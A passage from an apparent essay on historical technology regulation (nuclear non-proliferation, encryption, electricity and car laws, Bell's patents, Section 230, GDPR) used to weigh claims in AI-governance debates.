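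The British ban also had strong support from textile manufacturers, who did not want foreign mills to have their machines. The engineers who built the machines wanted to sell them to anyone. From 1825 the government licensed exports of some kinds of machinery, but it kept the ban on the most important textile machines. By the 1840s, workshops in Belgium, France and New England were making their own, and the engineers could argue that the law protected their foreign competitors. American software companies made the same argument in the 1990s, but no large American industry opposed them, because none profited from keeping encryption weak.

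### Disputes over access to encrypted data

Governments have mostly stopped trying to keep strong encryption from foreigners, and now argue with technology companies about access to encrypted data. Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, so the company cannot hand over readable messages even with a warrant. Police forces say this hides evidence of terrorism and child abuse. Most cryptographers reply that criminals and foreign spies would try to steal any key made for the police.

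The engineers who write the internet's technical standards have sided with the cryptographers. Vermeer reports that they refused an American request to change the standards to make lawful interception easier, saying the change would "harm network security". Recent events support them. In 2024 American officials found that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and, in some cases, into their systems for court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI, which had long complained about encryption, then advised Americans to use encrypted messaging apps.

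Adrian treats the export modes as further evidence against giving governments special access. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because an export key is weak against everyone, while a key held for the police could be as strong as any other. But both make systems more complex by adding code and procedures that people can get wrong, as the Clipper chip's designers did.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would have let authorities order messaging services to scan for images of child abuse, including in encrypted messages. After years of disagreement, EU member states agreed in November 2025 on a negotiating position without compulsory scanning.

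In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups, including those of people in other countries. Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from Britain, which left British customers with weaker protection than foreigners. American officials in the 1990s had intended foreigners to have the weaker protection. The American government objected to the British order, and in August 2025 its director of national intelligence said that Britain had dropped the demand. Within two months, newspapers reported a new order that applied only to British users.

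## Treaties and inspections: nuclear weapons

Anyone with a copy of PGP could encrypt their email, but a design for an atomic bomb is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, while uranium must be enriched from its natural 0.7% uranium-235 to around 90%. Making either material takes specialised plants, and few suppliers sell the equipment. This gives governments a chokepoint, an input or step that a rule can reach because few suppliers control it. But governments have also had a very strong motive to get past it, which is why Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as the fair test of the inevitability claim.

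### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to prevent a nuclear arms race. An international authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Officials working on an earlier version had reasoned that inspectors could never keep up with plants run by national governments. If such plants were banned, the existence of one would prove that its owner was cheating. Baruch added that no country should be able to veto its own punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

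The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the bombs destroyed first and inspections settled later. It had a veto in the Security Council, which never adopted the plan, and it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, collects scholars' explanations of why the plan failed. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics, though they regard the period as a rare time when great powers seriously discussed giving up a decisive weapon. Better drafting probably would not have saved the plan, because Stalin would still have had to open his country to foreigners and halt a bomb project that was well under way, while trusting the Americans to disarm at the end.

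### The 1968 treaty and its inspectors

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which countries began signing in 1968, required much less of the strongest states. It recognised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. These five agreed to pursue negotiations on disarmament and to help others with peaceful nuclear technology, and every other member promised never to acquire a bomb. Argentina called this "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. Boudreaux argues that the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting the bomb.

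Members without nuclear weapons must accept inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which the UN had helped set up in 1957. Its basic method is bookkeeping. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant's accounts show missing nuclear material, the cause could be theft, diversion to a bomb or a measurement error. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as enough for one bomb. A large plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, without the annual accounts clearly showing it. Inspectors therefore also check the accounts more often, seal containers and install cameras.

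For two decades, inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments declared. Iraq, an NPT member, took advantage of this to run a secret bomb programme, which inspectors uncovered only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then wrote an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access and lets them look for traces of undeclared work, but no country has to sign it.

The treaty was also weak because the countries most interested in a bomb could stay out, as India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil did. An essay republished by the history site Bunk calls the early treaty "more signal than barrier".

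### Suppliers, allies and sanctions

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common conditions for sales. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that the spread of the bomb depends largely on whether powerful states can stop suppliers from competing for customers. The superpowers did so for most of the Cold War, but she thinks the circumstances that made this possible may be eroding. Supplier controls also failed to stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and whose network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

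The United States promised to defend its allies, which gave them less reason to want a bomb and more to lose if they built one. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. It ratified the NPT in 1975 but continued the programme. It backed down when the United States threatened to end its support, and France cancelled the sale of a plant for separating plutonium. Taiwan also joined the treaty and kept working on a bomb. American pressure ended that work in the late 1970s and again in 1988.

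From 1976 American law threatened to cut off aid to countries that bought or sold the most sensitive nuclear equipment. Threats like these probably had their greatest effect on governments that never started a programme, so the effect is hard to see. But other aims could override the threats. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979, then restored it two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

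Vermeer notes that Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology from 1953, probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons but also led to much of the system that now limits them. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a country with power reactors is watched more closely, which makes a weapons programme easier to detect, and that it has more to lose from sanctions. In his view, fear that reactors would spread the bomb led people to take steps to prevent it.

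### The forecast and the count

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By the end of that decade, only seven or eight did. But Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban and had reason to stress the worst case, so the gap between his forecast and the outcome is a poor measure of what later policy achieved.

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, found that 31 countries had at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 had launched one, and ten had acquired usable weapons. The ten exclude Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet warheads in 1991 and sent them to Russia, because they did not build the weapons. Wellerstein, in *Proliferation, Nuclear*, gives the years in which eight of the ten first tested: the United States in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in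 1960, China in 1964, India in 1974, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Israel has never openly tested a weapon, but experts widely believe it has had them since the 1960s. South Africa built a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it before the end of apartheid. Nine countries therefore have nuclear weapons in 2026, and no other country has acquired them in the past 20 years.

Maas is right that most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes ended without a bomb, but only if the count includes countries that merely looked into the idea. By Bleek's count, 21 of 31 countries never acquired a weapon. Of the 17 that launched a programme, ten succeeded, and some of the other seven were forced to stop. Israeli bombers destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and inspectors dismantled its later programme after the Gulf War. Restraint was common among governments that were still deciding, but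 much less so once they had committed money and scientists.

### Why states stopped

Members of the NPT have rarely sought a bomb, but this does not show that the treaty stopped them, because governments that did not want one were the most willing to sign. Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries want a bomb and that ten of those 20 will build one whatever they sign. The other 80 countries all join the treaty, and so do ten of the 20, including five that will build a bomb. Five of the 90 members (about 6%) and five of the ten outsiders (50%) will then build one, so the treaty will look very effective even though it changed no country's decision.

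*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, discusses 13 quantitative studies of the treaty, with varying results. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who compiled the list, tried to account for countries' earlier preferences in their own study and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. But all such studies have few non-members to compare with members, because nearly every country has joined.

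Supporters of the treaty put more weight on how it works. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that inspections reduce each country's uncertainty about its neighbours, and that only North Korea has ever withdrawn. It adds that no country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea came closest, having secretly separated some plutonium before it left in 2003.

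Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, classified potential nuclear states by the threat they faced, their strength relative to their enemies, and their allies' protection. They argue that a state builds a bomb if it faces a serious threat that no ally reliably covers and is strong enough, or sufficiently shielded, to finish before an enemy attacks, a combination of conditions that few countries meet.

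Individual cases suggest that the NPT was seldom the main reason countries gave up their nuclear weapons programmes. Sweden had largely dropped its plans by the time it signed, because a bomb would have taken money from its conventional forces. Argentina and Brazil abandoned their rival programmes after military rule ended, and agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's plants, years before either joined the NPT. South Korea and Taiwan stopped under pressure from their ally, the United States. Cost alone did not stop governments that felt threatened enough, such as those of Pakistan and North Korea. But without the treaty, South Korea's programme would not have broken any commitment, and the United States would have had a weaker case for demanding that it stop. The treaty probably made other forms of pressure more effective, an effect that a study treating each cause separately would tend to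 miss.

### Large arsenals in few hands

The history of the leading powers supports Barnett and colleagues. All five permanent members of the Security Council had the bomb within 20 years of its invention. The nine nuclear states make up about 5% of the world's countries but have almost half its people. The promise to disarm did not slow the superpowers either. The United States had more than 31,000 warheads in 1967, and the Soviet arsenal grew from about 9,000 when the treaty opened for signature to about 40,000 in 1986. The world total has since fallen from around 70,000 to roughly 12,000 in 2025, mostly because the Cold War ended.

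Countries have also shown uneven restraint in the kinds of nuclear weapons they build. According to Maas, the United States chose not to pursue nuclear-powered cruise missiles, partly because of the risks. Russia has since built one and said in October 2025 that it had flown 14,000 km.

West Germany, Japan, Canada and Sweden could all have built nuclear weapons but did not, which does not fit Barnett and colleagues' prediction that rules fail against a technology this powerful. American protection may explain this restraint, at least for Japan and West Germany, because it was a close substitute for having a bomb. That is a good explanation, but it means that a government can supply a substitute even for the most powerful weapon ever made. It also means that some countries' restraint depended on the large American arsenal, so nuclear weapons might have spread further if the United States had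 disarmed. Rules and alliances strongly affected which countries have nuclear weapons, though they did not prevent their invention.

### The treaty in 2026

The NPT has 191 members, who meet about every five years to review it. The meeting that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to finish without an agreed statement. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), an important reason was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, but Iran refused to accept it and wanted the members to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records that negotiators had already cut much of the language on disarmament, including criticism of countries that are expanding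 their arsenals. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals had expired in February.

Iran is the hardest current test of nuclear inspections. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* names three things that may make an arms agreement viable: the ability to detect a serious violation, timely detection, and the response. Inspectors did detect a problem, and on 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to comply with its inspection agreement. Israel started bombing the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors have had no access to key sites since, according to Gauquelin and Zappei's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), so the attacks damaged Iran's plants but left outsiders knowing less about what remains. The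 board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council until 9 September 2026, when it voted 23 to 3 to do so, with China and Russia among those against.

Iranian politicians now openly discuss leaving the treaty, which allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice. In late November a senior member of parliament said that parliament would quickly pass a law to withdraw if Iran's leaders decided to, according to the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026). Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, told DW that Iran was better off using the threat as leverage than leaving, because leaving would signal an interest in a bomb and might bring further attacks. Monteiro and Debs would expect a threatened country without a protector to want the bomb, and they would expect its enemies to strike first. After two rounds of attacks since June 2025, Iran's leaders may conclude that accepting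 inspections did not protect them.

### The ban on biological weapons

Governments tried a treaty without inspectors for biological weapons. The United States gave up its own programme in 1969, partly because officials considered germs unreliable weapons and already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 then banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A country that suspected cheating could only consult the other members or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

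The Soviet Union was among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, and within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made medicines and hid work on weapons. The whole military programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a leak from a weapons plant, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat explanation plausible, took a team to the city in the early 1990s. They mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow band downwind of the laboratory.

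No proof came from inside the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the violation in 1992. Cheating on this scale went unproven for so long partly because vaccine-making equipment can also grow anthrax, whereas a uranium enrichment plant is much harder to disguise. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American companies' secrets.

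Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too until he toured their former weapons sites in December 1991.

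## Ownership, patent and liability rules: electricity, the transistor and the internet

Many rules let people use a technology but determine who may own it, who may copy it, what others may connect to it and who pays when it does harm. These rules attract less attention than bans, such as treaties that aim to keep nuclear and biological weapons out of people's hands, and some writers on AI policy say that general-purpose technologies developed without them.

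Williamson (2023), in *AI governance*, says that there was never a "law of steam, electricity or connected computing" and that inventors could release new uses of these technologies without asking permission. He concludes that governments should let AI develop under existing law and legislate only where that proves inadequate. In another article, he concedes that governments regulated some applications of these technologies.

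The concession has to cover several laws. The United States passed a steamboat safety law in 1838, when exploding boilers were killing passengers, and stricter ones in 1852 and 1871. The 1871 law required engineers, pilots and captains to hold federal licences (Lindsey 2026, *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*). Williamson could reply that steamboats are only one application of steam, but that reply doesn't work for Britain's Electric Lighting Act of 1882, which covered the public supply of electricity when lighting was almost its only use.

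### Britain's Electric Lighting Act

Members of Parliament had watched gas companies use local monopolies to charge high prices, and did not want electricity companies to do the same. According to Hansard, the official record of debates, Lord Sudeley told the House of Lords that the bill would prevent such monopolies and let towns buy electrical systems at a fair price.

Under the Act, a company needed permission from the Board of Trade, the ministry for commerce, to lay cables beneath the streets. After 21 years the town could buy the company's system for the second-hand value of the equipment, paying nothing for the business's expected profits. Critics later called this the "scrap metal" clause.

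The bill originally gave companies seven years, which the Commons raised to 15 and the Lords to 21. The minister responsible, Joseph Chamberlain, accepted the longer term because companies were now planning installations that cost hundreds of thousands of pounds, as Hansard records. Lewis Dillwyn, the member for Swansea, thought even 15 years was too long. He said the whole science of electric lighting was younger than that and a monopoly would hold back improvements.

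One can work out roughly what the clause cost an investor. If a company's profits grow at a yearly rate g and investors discount future money at a rate r, the share of the company's value that comes from profits after year n is

share = ((1 + g) / (1 + r))^n

*Shorting the Future* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2020) puts the usual return on British shares in the period at about 6%. At that rate, the proportions of value that fall after each proposed term are as follows.

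| Term before purchase | Steady profits | Profits growing 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years (first proposal) | 67% | 82% |
| 15 years (Commons) | 42% | 65% |
| 21 years (Act of 1882) | 29% | 55% |
| 42 years (amendment of 1888) | 9% | 30% |

The price paid for the equipment would have offset some of this loss. But a company with growing profits stood to lose much more under the clause than one with steady profits, so the burden was greatest for a new technology that investors expected to spread.

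Without the Act, companies would still have needed legal powers to dig up public streets. In *A Plea for Liberty*, an 1891 collection of essays against state intervention, Beauchamp Gordon recalled that the Commons faced a large number of electric lighting bills at the start of its 1882 session. Each company and town was asking for its own law to get these powers. The realistic alternative to one general Act was a long series of private ones, whose terms might have been better or worse.

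### The crash of 1882

*The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025) blames Britain's slow progress mainly on a stock market crash. In 1882 British electrical companies raised £2.2 million in cash from the public, far more than companies raised in any other country in those years. Nearly half went to Anglo-American Brush and the firms that had bought local rights from it. Brush sold arc lamps, which suited streets and large halls but were too bright for ordinary rooms.

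In August the directors of Brush paid out the money from the local firms as a special dividend, with a bonus for themselves. In December they asked shareholders for more money to repay undisclosed bank loans. The shares collapsed, and by the end of 1885 all but one of the local firms had closed, returning less than a tenth of the cash their investors had put in.

The timing supports Kennedy and Delargy. Investors bought electrical shares eagerly in the spring of 1882, when Parliament was already considering a harsher form of the purchase clause, and Brush's market value peaked around May, three months before the Act passed. Afterwards hardly anyone would lend to an electrical company. Robert Hammond, one of the country's ablest electrical engineers, closed his firm in 1885 for lack of money. Britain was also unlucky that William Siemens, who had built an electric railway in Ireland, died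 suddenly in November 1883, and his brother in Berlin moved the family's work on electric power to Germany.

Companies could also avoid the Act. Its controls relied on companies needing to use the streets, so two engineers in Liverpool ran their wires over the rooftops from 1883. The city bought their thriving company in 1896 for £405,000, above the £250,000 face value of its shares. Before 1914 local authorities bought 17 private companies, only one of them compulsorily, and the owners earned an average return of about 11% a year. Kennedy and Delargy conclude that investors' fears of the purchase clause were misguided.

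That conclusion relies on hindsight, because an investor in 1883 could not have known that towns would pay so well. Most of the 17 companies started after Parliament improved the terms in 1888, and three of them earned their investors no return. These returns also do not show how many companies never opened.

The fundraising figures suggest that the Act mattered more than the crash. New supply companies raised only £126,000 in the four years from 1883 to 1886, then £995,000 in 1887 and 1888, when investors expected Parliament to amend the Act and then saw it do so. Some companies had been waiting for the change. Fading memories of the crash may explain part of the jump, but equipment makers, who had suffered most from the crash, recovered much less.

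The Act's worst feature may have been that it let councils obstruct private companies and then do nothing themselves. In 1883 Brighton's council obtained permission to supply electricity but left it unused for years, while a private company lit parts of the town without permission. In late 1884 nobody in Britain was supplying electricity under the Act.

### Was gas too cheap?

Some historians think electricity had little chance in Britain because gas was so cheap. Shiman tested this in *Explaining the Collapse of the British Electrical Supply Industry in the 1880s* (1993) by comparing gas prices in dollars. In the early 1880s, a thousand cubic feet cost 79 cents in London and $2.25 in New York. He attributed only 21 cents of the difference to higher coal and labour costs in New York, and the rest to higher profits, inefficiency and bribes. American gas companies could therefore have cut their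 prices sharply to keep electric lighting out, but most did not.

Street lighting gives the clearest comparison. An arc lamp replaced about five gas lamps. In the mid-1880s American cities paid about 5 cents an hour for an arc lamp, or 1 cent for each gas lamp replaced, while a gas lamp cost 0.75 cents an hour at the New York price. Electric street lighting cost a third more than gas and was about ten times as bright. Shiman estimated that a British company could have charged 4.3 cents an hour for an arc lamp, because coal and labor were cheaper. But a London gas lamp burning five cubic feet an hour cost only about 0.4 cents, so electric light would have cost more than twice as much as gas. Officials in Chelsea found the same when they asked for bids.

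Cheap gas cannot fully explain Britain's slower adoption of electric light, because by 1885 New York was paying more than three times as much for electric light as for gas in its downtown streets. Shopkeepers in American cities wanted bright streets and pressed councils to install electric lamps. British councils studied the costs closely, and almost none would pay more for electric light than for gas. By 1891 the United States had nearly 2,000 central power stations, while Britain had 25 in 1889 by one count.

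Probably no single cause was enough. The crash ended the first boom, the Act discouraged a second until 1888, and cheap gas kept demand low throughout. In their earlier article, Kennedy and Delargy treated the Act as almost irrelevant. They later argued that it inhibited investment but that enterprising people could get round it, which fits the evidence better.

### Towns, voltages and the national grid

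American and German electricity companies also faced rules, but usually from cities and states. A bad rule in one place did not affect other places, and Thomas Edison's company in New York and Emil Rathenau's in Berlin gave others a model to copy. Berlin took a share of Rathenau's revenue and kept the right to buy his power stations, a right it used in 1915, so a purchase clause was not fatal in itself. In New York, after a lineman died on live wires above a crowded street in 1889, the mayor sent crews to cut down dangerous lines, and much of the city went back to gas for a time.

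American and German manufacturers also looked for daytime customers, such as tramways and factories, because a generator that runs only in the evening is expensive. British manufacturers had little money after the crash and mostly sold small lighting sets. The supply companies that appeared after 1888 had few capable British manufacturers to buy from.

The 1888 amendment ended the delay but left most electrical systems no bigger than a town. Alternating current can carry electricity long distances cheaply, and large power stations generate it more cheaply than small ones, but a company allowed to sell only within one town gains little from either. Sebastian de Ferranti planned to supply much of London from one station at Deptford, but in 1889 an official inquiry restricted him to part of the area he wanted. By the end of the First World War, London had about 70 electricity suppliers using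 ten different frequencies and 24 voltages. Newcastle, where industrialists and politicians from the same families wanted cheap power for factories, had a much larger and better network. In 1926 Parliament created the Central Electricity Board to build a national grid.

### The man with the red flag

Parliament had already tried to restrict steam vehicles on the roads. The Locomotive Act of 1865 limited any self-propelled vehicle to four miles an hour, or two in towns, and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag.

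Lawmakers were thinking of traction engines that weighed up to 14 tons and had been involved in fatal accidents. Carriage operators and railway companies, who had their own reasons to oppose steam on the roads, lobbied for limits. One member objected that the slower an engine went, the longer it would block traffic. In 1878 Parliament made the flag optional and let the walker ahead of the engine stay closer to it, but kept the speed limits. When small petrol cars reached Britain in the 1890s, the law treated them as traction engines because it covered every vehicle not pulled by an animal. In 1896 a new Act removed the walker requirement for light vehicles and raised their speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

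Lindsey repeats the common charge that these laws held the British car industry back by three decades and lost the country its early lead, but says in a footnote that proving this is beyond the scope of his article. The laws delayed petrol cars by ten years at most, since Karl Benz patented the first practical one in Germany in 1886. They may have done more damage to steam vehicles. A few British engineers had built light steam carriages around 1860 but had little reason to continue after 1865.

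Britain's car industry seems to have mostly recovered by 1913, when its factories made about 34,000 motor vehicles, compared with about 45,000 in France. Britain had overtaken Germany, where the car was invented and no such law had held the industry back. All three countries were far behind the United States, which made nearly half a million thanks to Henry Ford's methods and a much bigger market.

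The law was not the only obstacle to cars in Britain in the 1890s either. Harry Lawson, the promoter who organised a drive from London to Brighton to celebrate the 1896 Act, had bought up the main patents and sold shares in overvalued car companies. Several soon failed, much as the lighting companies had in the 1880s.

### Bell's patents

Bell Labs invented the transistor, the tiny switch on which modern electronics depends, in December 1947. Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, which ran most American telephone lines and bought nearly all its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric. In 1949 the government sued, arguing that this arrangement shut other manufacturers out, and asked a court to separate the two companies.

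AT&T and the U.S. government settled in January 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license all its existing patents, nearly 8,000 of them, to other American companies without charge. It could still charge reasonable royalties on later patents. It also had to limit its business to telecommunications and government work.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) uses patent citations to measure how free access to Bell's patents affected other inventors, since inventors who build on earlier work cite the earlier patents. It compares how often later inventors cited Bell's patents with how often they cited a control group of other companies' patents that were the same age, in the same field and cited equally often before the lawsuit.

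After the decree, inventions that built on Bell's patents increased relative to the control group, and the increase lasted. In an earlier version of the study, circulated in 2017, Watzinger and colleagues estimated the increase at 17%, mostly from young and small companies.

The increase appeared only outside telecommunications. The decree removed the legal barrier to copying Bell's inventions, so small companies in other industries could use the patents to make and sell products. The market for telephone equipment stayed closed. Its main customer, AT&T, still bought from Western Electric, so a free patent was worth little to a rival manufacturer.

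Bell began licensing the transistor in 1952, before the decree, for an advance of $25,000, and taught the licensees how to make it. Early licensees included Texas Instruments and the company that became Sony. Three of the same economists, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, reported in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (2022) that use of the transistor in other fields rose sharply after 1952, and that the teaching mattered as well as the licences. The government's lawsuit was already three years old when the licensing began, so Bell's managers had good reason to look generous. Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, credited the lawsuit with giving independent chip makers their start.

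The ban on other businesses kept Bell, which had invented the transistor, from selling chips on the open market, so the chip industry grew up around companies such as Texas Instruments and Fairchild. The ban also covered software. When Bell's researchers wrote the Unix operating system around 1970, AT&T could not market it as a product and instead let universities have it for a small fee. Programmers at Berkeley improved it, and in 1983 they released a version that included the internet's communication rules, which helped those rules spread.

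### Opening the telephone network

AT&T also controlled what its customers could attach to a telephone. In the 1950s it tried to stop the sale of the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece to keep others in the room from overhearing. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones, sided with AT&T, but an appeals court overruled it in 1956. In 1968 the FCC allowed the Carterfone, a device that connected two-way radios to the telephone network, and struck down AT&T's general ban on other companies' equipment.

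AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from it before connecting their own equipment. In the late 1970s the FCC replaced this requirement with technical standards and a standard plug, so anyone whose equipment met the standards could sell it without AT&T's permission. Modems, which let computers exchange data over telephone lines, soon became cheap consumer products.

In 1980 the FCC also left computer services sold over telephone lines unregulated, but required AT&T to offer the lines themselves to everybody on equal terms. Three years later it exempted computer services from the per-minute fees that long-distance telephone companies paid to local ones. Internet providers could therefore rent ordinary business lines, and most American households paid nothing extra for a long local call. Many Europeans paid by the minute, which discouraged them from staying online.

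Brookings' *History’s message about regulating AI* argues that governments regulated fair access to the telephone but not its wires and switches, and that AI rules should likewise target effects rather than the technology itself. But the two are hard to separate in the telephone's case, because the fair-access rule determined which machines people could build and connect. The FCC also had to write detailed technical standards to make the rule work.

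Under a different rule, people in France also went online, but on a network that worked very differently. The state telephone company launched Minitel in 1982 and gave households a small terminal for free. It ran the network, approved the services and added the charges to customers' bills. By the 1990s there were several million terminals, and people used them to book trains, check bank accounts and send messages. Minitel put much of France online a decade before the web, but it did not let users attach whatever they liked. The open internet displaced it, and France closed the service in 2012.

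### Liability for what users write

In the 1990s American courts had to decide whether online services were responsible for their users' messages. In 1991 a judge held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter, because it did not review what it carried. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable for a message accusing an investment firm of fraud, because Prodigy removed some offensive posts. Under these rulings, a company that moderated its service took on more legal risk than one that did not.

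Congress reversed this in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. The law bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else wrote, and it protects services that remove material in good faith. A federal appeals court interpreted the protection broadly in 1997, ruling that AOL was not liable for hoax messages about a Seattle man even though he had told the company about them.

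The evidence that Section 230 created social media is weaker than the law's reputation suggests. eBay and Amazon, which both depended on what users posted, were already in business in 1995. Section 230 has applied nationwide since 1996, so there is no American internet without its protection to use as a comparison. The European Union gave websites a narrower protection in 2000, which lasts until they learn of illegal material, so a lack of protection in Europe cannot explain why the largest platforms are American. American companies also had a huge market with one language and more venture capital.

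Copyright is a better comparison because Section 230 does not cover it. Since 1998, American websites have been protected from copyright claims only if they remove infringing material when its owner complains. They built large systems to do this, and YouTube now scans uploads for copyrighted music and film. They have no such legal reason to remove defamation. The law is the most obvious reason the same companies treat these two kinds of unlawful material so differently.

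Liability rules can also affect investment. In 2008 an appeals court ruled that the cable company Cablevision did not infringe copyright by storing its customers' recordings on its own computers. The economist Josh Lerner compared venture capital in the United States and Europe before and after the ruling. He estimated that American cloud computing firms gained between $728 million and $1.3 billion in extra investment over two and a half years.

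A court can change a technology's design by holding a company liable. Napster let people copy songs from one another's computers and kept a central index of who had what. In 2001 the courts ordered it to block copyrighted songs, and it shut down. Programmers then wrote file-sharing software without a central index, so that no single company could switch it off. Sharing continued and became harder to control.

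### Europe's privacy law and apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, added legal duties for online companies, whereas Section 230 had removed them. A company needs a lawful reason to collect personal data, must let people see and delete their data, and can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide revenue.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half in the following months. Most of the apps that left had few users. The fall in new apps mattered more, because developers cannot tell beforehand which app will become popular. If success is that unpredictable, halving the number of new apps also halves the number of successes.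 The researchers estimated that the law would reduce app use by about a third in the long run.

The estimate is uncertain because the law affected the whole store at once, which left no unaffected apps for comparison, and because Google was tightening its own requirements for developers in 2018. The study also did not measure the value of the privacy that people gained, and some of the missing apps may have made their money by selling data that users would rather have kept private.

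The law also reduced the number of outside companies that websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that the number was 15% lower a week after the law took effect. Websites tended to drop the smaller companies, which increased the share held by Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer in advertising. Bell's decree, by contrast, had helped young companies at the expense of the dominant one.

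### Why the effects lasted differently

None of these rules decided whether a technology arrived, which fits the inevitability claim. But none of these governments was trying to prevent one. Chamberlain wanted electric light, and the FCC wanted people to use computers. These cases therefore cannot show that a determined ban on a general-purpose technology would have failed. The technologies developed under rules specific to them, and some of the freedom Williamson admires came from those rules.

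The delays were mostly short. Investment in British electricity revived as soon as Parliament moved to change the terms, and the car industry caught up with Germany's within 17 years of the 1896 Act. The effects on who owned the technologies and what form they took lasted much longer, because people had built companies and equipment around the rules. AT&T did not regain the right to sell computers until 1984, when it gave up its local telephone companies, and by then other companies dominated the market. Britain's north-east, which had the country's best electricity network, ran at a different frequency from the new national grid's standard, and converting its customers' motors and machines took until the 1940s.

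## Subsidies and performance standards: solar power and cleaner cars

The patent, telephone and liability rules affected technologies that companies already wanted to build. Governments have also tried to speed up technologies that the market was neglecting, either by paying people to buy them or by setting a standard that existing products could not meet.

The idea behind this is differential technological development, Nick Bostrom's 2002 term for speeding up safer technologies relative to dangerous ones. It is compatible with his conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability, because the order in which capabilities arrive can still matter. Drago argues that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields, and his main example is the support that kept renewable energy going until it could compete with fossil fuels. He overstates renewables' share of the world's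 electricity as close to half. That is roughly their share of generating capacity, but they supply only about a third of the electricity because panels produce nothing at night and turbines need wind.

### From Japanese and German roofs to cheap panels

Bell Labs demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. The main early customers for solar cells were satellite builders, who cared little about price. In 1980 solar panels still cost about $29 per watt in 2015 dollars, so enough panels to light a 60-watt bulb in full sun cost more than $1,700.

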